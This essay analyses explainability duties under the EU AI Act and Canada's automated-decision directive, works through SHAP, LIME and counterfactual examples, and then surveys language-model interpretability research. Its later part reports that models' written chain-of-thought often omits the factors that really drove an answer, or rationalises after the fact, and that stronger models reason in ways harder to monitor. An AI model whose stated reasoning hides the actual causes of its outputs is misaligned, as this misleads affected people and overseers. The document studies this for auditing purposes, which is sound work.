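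There is also a gap between what providers owe and what deployers need. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems in Section 3 of the same chapter, but the individual right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it has complied with Article 13 even though the city still cannot explain a decision to the person affected. The instructions must also include, where applicable, characteristics relevant to explaining the output, which helps the city somewhat, but a careful buyer would specify in the contract what information it needs.

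In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance when they analysed a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care, partly by predicting how much longer each patient will need to stay. The Act mostly regulates the relationship between the company that provides such a system and the hospital that deploys it, and covers little of what clinicians need in order to use the predictions well. The researchers argue that explanation methods could help to fill that gap but could not meet all of the Act's requirements by themselves.

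### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

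If a system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that starts using an opaque model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore run it for nearly three years before these duties apply. A bank with an unchanged model would have no deadline. If retraining a model every year counts as a significant change, however, the duties could apply much sooner to both.

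The Omnibus did not change Articles 13, 14 and 26, but it made Articles 11 and 27 easier to comply with. Deployers may reuse parts of the impact assessment they prepared under data protection law, and smaller companies may describe their systems on a simplified form. This fits the idea that burden depends on a provider's capacity. But a company with 20 employees can sell a model that scores 100,000 people, so a provider's size is a poor guide to how much evidence those people need.

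Article 86 did not change either, and the Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems do not apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also exempts them from the whole Act, including Article 86. Someone who relied on the article today would probably lose, though the text leaves room for argument.

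The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and access to information are also unchanged, because under the amended Act only two articles, both on processing personal data, affect the GDPR. The rules could still change, since the Omnibus is only one part of a broader package that the Commission published in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

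One of the two exceptions, the new Article 4a, makes important evidence of bias easier to obtain. Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not oblige them to look for bias, but a city in the EU that has never compared its error rates between ethnic groups will find it harder to give data protection law as the reason.

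### The Canadian levels

Canada's federal government matches its requirements to the stakes more finely than the AI Act does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about people. Before using such a system, the department completes a questionnaire and publishes the result, which places the system at one of four levels. In the directive's 2023 version, the levels have these consequences:

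| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | May be automated | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | May be automated | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

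Instead of consulting experts, a department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. In either case, it must make the findings public.

The duty to explain has only two forms. For decisions with little impact, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. For decisions with more impact, it must give the person a meaningful, plain-language explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. A decision with permanent effects gets the same kind of explanation as one whose effects are hard to reverse, and the extra protection comes from more review. This is a reasonable way to spend money if experts find more faults than explanations reveal, as in the invented example above. But a person whom a model only selects for a check would probably receive no individual explanation, because the department has not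 yet denied her anything.

The directive also sets the terms of expert access in advance. A department that buys proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government retains the right to test the system for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and may let outsiders examine it. These terms add little burden if they are in the contract from the start. They would keep a department from ending up like a city that no longer has the model behind last year's decisions. It is unclear whether they would have given South Wales Police the training data that its supplier withheld, since the directive mentions software components but not data.

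The main weakness is that the department proposing the system also fills in the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers determine how much scrutiny follows. Publication makes it harder to understate the risks, but a department may still be too optimistic about its own project. The directive is also an internal government rule. It provides for measures against departments that break it, but not for compensation to people who should have received an explanation.

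### Fixed levels or case-by-case review

Fixed levels are more predictable if a provider can tell which one applies, but that is not always easy. The AI Act's list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to reclaim them. A city might argue that its model does neither, because it only chooses whom to check. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission had published draft guidelines on classification by July 2026, so some uncertainty remained two years after the Act entered into force.

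They also take much less work to apply. Officials can answer 106 questions without training 40 copies of a model, and no regulator could run such an experiment on every high-risk system in Europe. Schnurr proposes a compromise in which standards bodies and authorities develop guidance for each field. Hundreds of lenders could then rely on one careful study of credit-scoring models, and a small provider would not have to pay for its own. The guidance would need regular updates, because a study of one generation of models may be of little use for the next.

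Case-by-case review can fit the required evidence more closely to the system than fixed levels can. The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so the same duties apply to a 12-factor scorecard and a neural network that score the same loan applicants. The Canadian questionnaire does better because it also covers the algorithm, but no fixed level can account for a later finding that one model selects correctly paid members of a minority four times as often as everyone else.

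But flexibility favours whoever takes part in the discussion. A provider can describe its costs to the regulator in detail, while the people its model scores seldom know about the discussion. Under the method for AI risk evaluations, the provider's burden counts at every step after suitability, but the interests of the people at risk count only through the estimate of that risk. A fixed minimum protects them better because it applies whether or not they take part.

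Neither approach works well if nobody has defined what counts as a valid explanation. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed official documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that these often relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because there was no consensus on what makes one valid. The AI Act and the Canadian directive have the same problem. None of the directive's levels requires a department to test whether an explanation is faithful, so a department can give a "meaningful explanation" that is clear and prompt but wrong.

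The best arrangement is probably a fixed minimum of evidence plus case-by-case review. The AI Act already has a similar rule for source code. An authority may demand a high-risk system's code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and testing and documentation have proved insufficient. A legislature could write a comparable rule for interpretability evidence, requiring documentation and faithfulness tests from every provider in a field, and expert access when the stakes are high or the results look suspicious. A provider could avoid a particular form of evidence by showing that a less burdensome one reveals as much. Because this rule includes a necessity test, it would be easier to defend against a company's challenge than a demand for full access in every case.

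## What explanation methods show about scoring models

A law that requires faithfulness tests helps only if explanation methods can pass them and a faithful explanation is useful to the person who receives it. For models that score people from tables of data, researchers mostly discuss counterfactual explanations and two methods that produce feature attributions, SHAP and LIME. All of these methods change a model's inputs and record what happens to the output, so they work with almost any model and do not require the provider to reveal its internals. But they measure different things, and they can disagree even on a model with only two inputs.

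### How the methods work

Suppose the benefits office scored recipients on two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Input *a* measures how often a recipient moved house, and *b* how often she reported her income late. The score is

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.4ab

and the city checks everyone who scores above 0.5. Because of the last term, late reports raise the score only for people who also move. A recipient with a = b = 1 scores 0.7, so the city checks her.

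SHAP divides a score among the inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a game among players who cooperate. The calculation needs a reference, meaning a person or population to compare the recipient with. It starts from the reference's values, replaces them one by one with the recipient's, and records how much each replacement changes the score. Since the changes depend on the order of replacement, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the formula for the share of input *j*:

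φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the recipient's values and the others have the reference's. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The shares add up to the difference between the recipient's score and the average score of the reference.

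The reference is someone who never moved and never reported late, (0, 0), with a score of 0.1. If *a* changes first, it raises the score by 0.2, and *b* then raises it by 0.4. If *b* changes first, the score stays at 0.1, and *a* then raises it by 0.6. The share of *a* is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and the share of *b* is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, so moving house is the main reason for the check.

The shares change if the same recipient is compared with someone who moved just as often but always reported on time, (1, 0), and has a score of 0.3. Replacing *a* changes nothing, so its share is 0 and *b* gets the whole difference of 0.4. Late reporting is now the only reason given, although the model, the recipient and the decision are the same.

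Engineers usually average over a reference population. If nobody in it reported late and a proportion *m* moved as often as she did, while the rest never moved, *a* gets 0.4(1 − m) and *b* gets 0.2 + 0.2m. *b* becomes the main reason once more than a third of the population has moved. Her letter could therefore give a different main reason depending on whether she is compared with all recipients in the city or only with those in a district with many short leases.

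LIME explains the recipient's score by generating artificial people who resemble her, running the model on them, and finding the weighted sum of the inputs that best matches their scores. The weights are the explanation, and close to (1, 1) they would be about 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*. They show how quickly the score changes with each input, so they need not add up to any particular total. Engineers can measure the fit by averaging the squared differences between the weighted sums and the model's scores. But the artificial people are generated at random, so a second run can give different weights.

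To find a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the most similar set of inputs that leads to the other decision. Someone has to choose how to measure similarity. In the example, the recipient would have escaped the check if *a* had been 0.67 or if *b* had been 0.5. If the software changes one input at a time and treats both scales alike, it reports the smaller change, which is that she should have moved a third less often.

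| Method | *a*, moving house | *b*, late reports |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, compared with (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| LIME, weight near (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual, changing this input alone | From 1 to 0.67 | From 1 to 0.5 |

Every row is true of the model, so a faithfulness test would not show which one the city should send. Her complaint is a better guide. If she asks why the city did not check her neighbour, who moved just as often, the comparison with (1, 0) answers that question. If she wants to know whether moving house counted at all, that comparison would mislead her badly. A deployer that sends SHAP values should at least state the reference, because without it nobody can interpret them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", gives a court some basis for insisting on this.

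### Why an odd explanation rarely overturns a decision

Lawyers often hope that a person will read an explanation, notice something absurd in it and get the decision reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine mathematically whether this can work. They consider only whether a decision is mistaken by the decision-maker's own standards, leaving discrimination aside. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it refuses anyone whose probability of repaying is below a threshold. They distinguish four levels of contestability, given here with the strongest first.

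| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The bank is wrong about her, because she would repay | Facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic | Her true data do not justify a refusal under the bank's threshold | Errors in her data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor, together with a sound intuition |
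| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar to her | LIME, together with a sound intuition |

An anchor is a short rule, such as "a long loan and little money in the current account", that almost always leads to the same decision for similar people.

The proof for counterfactuals uses two applicants so similar that they deserve the same decision, and a model that refuses one and accepts the other. At least one of these decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake was the refusal or the acceptance.

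In the paper's counterexamples, each applicant has a single value between 0 and 1, which equals her true probability of repaying. The bank should lend to applicants above 0.5, but its faulty model lends to those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have received the loan at 0.26. She is right to suspect the model, but the bank should refuse applicants at either value. LIME can mislead in a similar way. For an applicant at 0.6, it correctly shows that the model's score falls as the value rises, even though the true probability of repaying increases. Yet the model is right to accept her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

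Researchers trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records without limiting its size. The tree rejected an applicant who had requested a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had requested 1,382. LIME also indicated that a larger loan improved her chances of approval. Favoring the larger loan is absurd, but that does not show that she would have repaid it.

The explanation is quite informative about the decision tree, which was right in 68% of the test cases. Lending to everyone would have been right slightly more often, because 70% of the borrowers were good risks. The applicant could not demand her loan on this ground, but a regulator who saw the explanation would have good reason to ask for the model's test results.

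The proofs also assume that the person's intuition is correct, and it may not be. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can be alike in every other respect, but only the 18-year-old can sign a loan contract. A higher income usually makes repayment more likely, though a very high one may come from irregular self-employment.

### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a person needs a different kind of evidence, the simplest being an error in her data. If she proves that the bank recorded her income incorrectly, and the model accepts her when given the correct figure, the bank can hardly defend its refusal without questioning its own model. To show this, she needs a copy of her data and what the researchers call what-if access, which lets her run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

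She may also have relevant facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The researchers prove that additional facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of them. No bank has a model that can take into account every fact an applicant might bring, so in practice an official has to judge how much weight to give a new fact. The official should be most willing to listen when the model is inaccurate in general or uncertain about this person.

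The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 accept her. Whichever decision is right, a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. The researchers therefore want companies to tell each person how much the models disagree about their case.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If refusal is the right decision, the 30 models that accept her are wrong and the bank's model is right. The 30% describes the risk in picking a model, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. Still, the models disagree about the applicant herself, whereas a counterfactual may only reveal a mistake about somebody else. Their disagreement is a good reason for an official to look at her file again, but not clearly a reason to grant the loan.

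The researchers think all three kinds of evidence could fall under the GDPR. The right to express one's point of view would cover additional facts, and the right to an explanation could include what-if access and a report on multiplicity. They conclude that a company offering only standard explanations has not done enough. They would require considerably more than the CJEU, which suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy a customer's right to information.

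### What counterfactuals let people contest

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more optimistic, largely because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, and require only the first. By that standard, the applicant whom the bank would have accepted for a slightly larger loan has a good case for a review, even though she has not shown that she deserves the loan.

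They also consider discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful. If a counterfactual shows that an employer's model would have invited a man to an interview had he been white, he doesn't have to infer anything about similar applicants, because the explanation describes exactly the treatment he objects to. Often an applicant will need more than a counterfactual. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. A counterfactual could establish that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it did not matter for the work.

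An explanation that helps someone contest a decision will rarely help her get a better one next time. To improve her chances, she needs to know how things she can change, such as her savings, affect the decision, whereas to allege discrimination she needs to know how her sex, age or origin affected it. She may also need to know about combinations of these characteristics, because a model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Five protected characteristics give 31 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value.

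In another of their cases, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that the prediction would change if he ate meat. The model's general pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But it does not fit this man, who has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and too much iron. The counterfactual can help him see that he should tell the hospital about his condition, which may well overturn the prediction, although the counterfactual alone does not prove it wrong. Explanations can therefore help people find the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want, but someone without medical knowledge might miss the connection.

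Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, she will discover the mistake only if the counterfactual happens to concern that ratio. Showing her the file takes less effort and is more reliable.

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the subject. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Letting people choose the questions matters because whoever controls a model can shape its explanations, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warned in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The caseworker would be the expensive part of the proposal, and the expense would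 be hard to justify for a request for payslips, but much less so for a decision about prison.

### Explanation cards

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would have received a loan with $14,000. She decides to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. With a complex model, either assumption could be false.

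One paper proposes that the provider attach an explanation card, which states in plain language what the recipient may and may not conclude. The paper derives the mathematical conditions for two types of card, one for counterfactuals and one for SHAP, and gives examples built from public data. It does not test the cards on applicants or doctors, so it is still unknown whether they prevent misunderstandings.

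In the loan example, a decision tree refuses an applicant without savings but would accept him if he saved 100 German marks. According to the card, the acceptance would hold as long as his savings stay above 100 marks and he does not open a checking account. A new job or another dependant could also change the result. The warning about the checking account is useful to the applicant but awkward for the lender, who would have to explain why opening an ordinary account could lead to a refusal.

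The main theorem on counterfactuals shows that a single counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model's behaviour unless the provider also supplies a region, around the applicant or the counterfactual, in which the advice remains valid. Without that region, the counterfactual fixes the model's decision at only one point, and its decisions elsewhere could be almost anything. The region may be tiny, but the card would show that too. For a decision tree, the provider can read the region from the tree's branches. A neural network has no branches, so its provider would need another way to establish the region, and an estimate from a few samples would not give the same guarantee.

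The SHAP card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. In one example, the SHAP values for age rise with age, so the doctor might conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, when it would actually be lower. Changing age also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, which a plot of the SHAP values for age does not show. In another example, from a model made of many large decision trees, similar patients of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

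To build the card, the researchers take the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, vary each one's age and record how much the predictions change. They draw the results as a band around the SHAP values. The doctor can read the plot in the natural way if the band is narrow, but the card includes a warning against doing so if it is wide.

The problem disappears in additive models, such as the benefits office's 12-factor scorecard, where each input contributes separately. SHAP would return the points for each factor, measured against the average recipient, but the city could have read those points from the scorecard. SHAP is therefore most dependable for models that people can already interpret without it.

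### Scores for ten methods under the AI Act

A provider that has to choose a method for the AI Act might look for a ranking. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer one. They selected ten methods that at least 10 of 30 survey papers discuss, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. These fall into three groups:

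- Faithfulness covers whether the method names inputs that do not matter, misses inputs that do, or leaves out part of the model's reasoning.
- Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether an attacker can distort them.
- Complexity covers how short and how detailed the explanation is.

A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's score for an article is the average of its three weighted group scores, up to 1. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, the team's ratings give the following results for five of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to extract if-then rules from a model, and DiCE generates counterfactuals.

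| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the provider's transparency and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76). LIME, anchors and DiCE do not qualify for Article 11 because they explain single cases, while the documentation has to describe the whole model.

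The ratings are the weak point. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then checked them against the literature and changed every one. That is somewhat reassuring, but a draft rating can still influence the final one. The rankings held when the researchers moved the legal weights up and down by as much as 0.2. They did not run the same test on the ratings, where a modest change matters more. If SHAP had received 3 instead of 5 both for naming only the inputs that matter and for missing none, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just behind anchors.

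A sceptic could defend that lower rating. In the two-input example, SHAP gives moving house no share when one reference is used, although fewer moves would have spared the recipient the check. None of the seven properties covers the choice of reference. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores are not proof of compliance and are meaningful only in comparison with those of the other methods. A provider can use the scores to shortlist methods, but a court should give them little weight as evidence about a particular model.

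### Whether technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction"

Some critics think choosing a better method would not help. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally comply with a duty to explain without telling the customer anything she can use. He reports that lawyers who saw the output of such methods did not know how to interpret it. His deeper objection is that the methods give causes rather than the justification the law requires. A judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons for the judgment, so a bank that relies on a credit score should also set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the argument that connects them.

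*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that legal explanations presuppose intelligible causes and a normative justification, and that most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. On this view, a counterfactual cannot connect a statistical pattern to a legitimate reason for a decision.

The critics are right that a list of SHAP values is not a legal ground for a decision, but a legal justification does not answer a complaint about what caused the output. Górski hopes that language models, supported by logical rules, will eventually write such justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods. That could make complaints about the cause harder to resolve, because a persuasive text might hide a faulty model, and he acknowledges that language models present false information as fact.

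Both works also concede that the methods have uses inside an organisation. Engineers can use them to look for bugs and biases, according to Górski, and they may assist audits, according to *An Uninterpretable Right*. Bordt and colleagues see a role for them where everyone involved wants to improve the system. These uses have legal value too. An auditor who finds that a larger loan request improves an applicant's chances can have the bank correct the model for all later applicants, including those who would never have complained. The auditor can also test a suspected fault by changing the model and measuring the result, which a customer who has only a letter cannot do.

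The charge that explanations are fiction applies to a deployer that forwards an explanation method's raw output to the affected person and considers its duty done, but not to one that uses that output as a starting point for investigation and then tells the person both the grounds for the decision and the factors that influenced the model.

### Which method serves which legal step

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) found that different areas of law need explanations with different properties. A dispute over one decision calls for an explanation of that decision, while a dispute over a system's safety may call for an account of the whole model. The proportionality test needs both, at different steps. The paper also found that no existing method fully met the legal requirements, mainly because of doubts about their faithfulness.

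| Method | Legal step it can serve | What has to accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for many people | Suitability, to find patterns that may not last, and balancing, to find inputs that stand in for origin | The reference population, and a test of what happens when engineers remove the suspect input |
| SHAP values for one person | The explanation owed to the affected person | The reference, and a warning if the inputs interact strongly |
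| LIME | An auditor's first search for odd patterns, before any step | Repeated runs, a measure of fit, and confirmation by another method |
| Counterfactual explanation | The explanation owed to the affected person, and grounds for a review | The region in which it holds |
| The person's own what-if questions | The effective remedy, especially for alleged discrimination or wrong data | A copy of her data, and help with choosing the questions |

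None of these methods helps much at the necessity step, because an explanation of the opaque model does not show how well the scorecard performs, though SHAP values might help engineers choose the scorecard's 12 factors. The methods also affect how much less intrusive the scorecard is than the opaque model. That difference shrinks if the city can give every recipient a faithful explanation of the opaque model, including the explanation's reference and limits, and let her test her own file. Sending her only a list of weights that changes from one run to the next would not reduce the difference.

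## What interpretability research shows about large language models

SHAP and counterfactual explanations suit models with a fixed list of inputs. A large language model has no such list, because it takes in whatever letters and notes are in a case file. It generates text piece by piece, so a deployer can use it to draft a whole decision, including the reasons.

Suppose the benefits office stops payments to people who miss an appointment without a good excuse. A recipient writes that her child was ill. A language model reads her letter and file and drafts a rejection, citing the lack of a doctor's note. Her letter contains mistakes typical of someone who learned the language as an adult, and she suspects that they counted against her. To answer her, the city would have to show that the missing note, not her language mistakes, led the model to draft the rejection.

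### Changing the file

The most direct test is to change the file and run the model again. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a version of this test for written reasoning. *Position* (2026) has researchers alter the factors that the model's reasoning called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes to match. In the recipient's case, an expert would add a doctor's note. The expert should also leave the note out and correct the grammar, since that is the factor she suspects. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to different drafts, and the expert has to run each version many times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

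| Version of the file | Rejections in 30 drafts |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 |
| With a doctor's note | 3 |
| Without a note, grammar corrected | 9 |

The stated reason is true but incomplete. A note would nearly always have saved her, but better grammar usually would have too. An expert who tested only the stated reason would have missed the effect of grammar.

Thirty drafts of each version are enough to detect an effect as large as the drop from 80% to 30%, which has a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 72 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, the expert would need about 290 drafts of each version. That is still far easier than comparing the city's two scoring models, because no caseworker has to check anyone.

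In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated such investigations. Their AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed two of the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a city could afford one for every contested draft.

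However, someone has to think of the right change. The researchers trust the measured effects of their edits, but they expect many of the agent's broader explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. An edit can also change more than one thing. For example, correcting a letter's grammar can make it sound more formal. Evidence about the model's reasoning or internal activity is therefore useful if it suggests which changes to try or reveals causes that no clean edit can isolate.

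| Source of evidence | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The prompt | The steps the model writes before its answer | They change the prompt or the steps |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Internal activity at one point | Scores for concepts | They use labelled examples, or edit the activity |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and its response | A graph of internal steps | They suppress a step and watch the response |
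| Translation into text | Internal activity at one point | A description in words | They try to rebuild the activity from the description |

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A caseworker can read it without special tools. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful when the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning and does not bypass it. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. In the invented results above, reasoning that mentioned only the doctor's note would be incomplete.

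Researchers usually test completeness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual baseline is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Like a hint, the mistakes in the recipient's letter can affect the result without appearing in the reasoning.

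Another 2025 study, by Arcuschin and colleagues, asked models pairs of questions without planting hints, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, has probably fitted at least one argument to its answer. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning showed it in only 0.04%. The same model can therefore look very unfaithful or almost perfectly faithful depending on the test, so a court would learn very little from a provider that quotes a single figure.

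Other researchers alter the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how they ask for an answer without any reasoning, rephrase the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning. The reasoning may still be true, but the city could hardly claim that it produced the decision.

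*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This is a problem for the recipient, because a model may need written steps to add up a year of irregular wages but can probably judge whether a letter sounds credible without them. The city should trust the written reasoning more for the wages than for the letter.

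The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one type of hint. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models can go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 figures may therefore be too optimistic for the strongest current models.

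Providers can train models to mention hints, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions, so a good score on hint tests is weak evidence about benefit letters.

The city might instead ask the model afterwards why it rejected the excuse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict how changes in a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They also trained models to give open-ended explanations, which helped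 weak AI models that read them but misled strong ones with confident predictions that were often wrong.

Written reasoning therefore adds almost no proof of validity beyond outcome data. It helps a person contest a decision by naming reasons that an expert can test, but it may well omit the factor the person suspects. For example, a caseworker has an excellent reason to stop a draft if the reasoning mentions the recipient's foreign name, but learns little about whether the name mattered if it doesn't appear.

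### Probes and sparse autoencoders

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. The simplest tool for finding concepts in them is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. To build one for the benefits office, an expert might collect 1,000 letters by native speakers and 1,000 by non-native speakers, run the model on them all, and train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its accuracy on new letters shows whether the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

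A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. This matters to the recipient because a model that predicts text well is likely to represent how a writer uses the language, even if this never affects a decision. The probe would therefore not prove her complaint, but it would give her grounds to ask for the test with corrected grammar.

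A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation *h* as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here *d* is the direction of a feature and *z* is its strength, which is zero for most features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They then change its strength to test whether it affects the model's behavior.

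*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers copied the strengths of five features from one prompt into another. This should have switched the model's preferred verb. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the edit worked in none of 512 cases with standard SAEs. After a correction to the SAEs, it worked in 9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 18% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Editing more features might work better, but an expert witness could not assume that a few plausibly labelled features control what the model writes.

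The features also need to be compared with simpler tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons, which need no extra training, to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A city that has labelled examples should probably train a classifier on them.

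Probes and SAEs can help with validity by revealing that a model represents something it should not use, so the deployer knows what to test. They are the most practical internal methods for routine oversight because they need little enough computation to run on every draft. They are much less useful to a person contesting a decision, because she has to prove what caused it, and a concept score shows only that the information was present.

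### Circuit tracing

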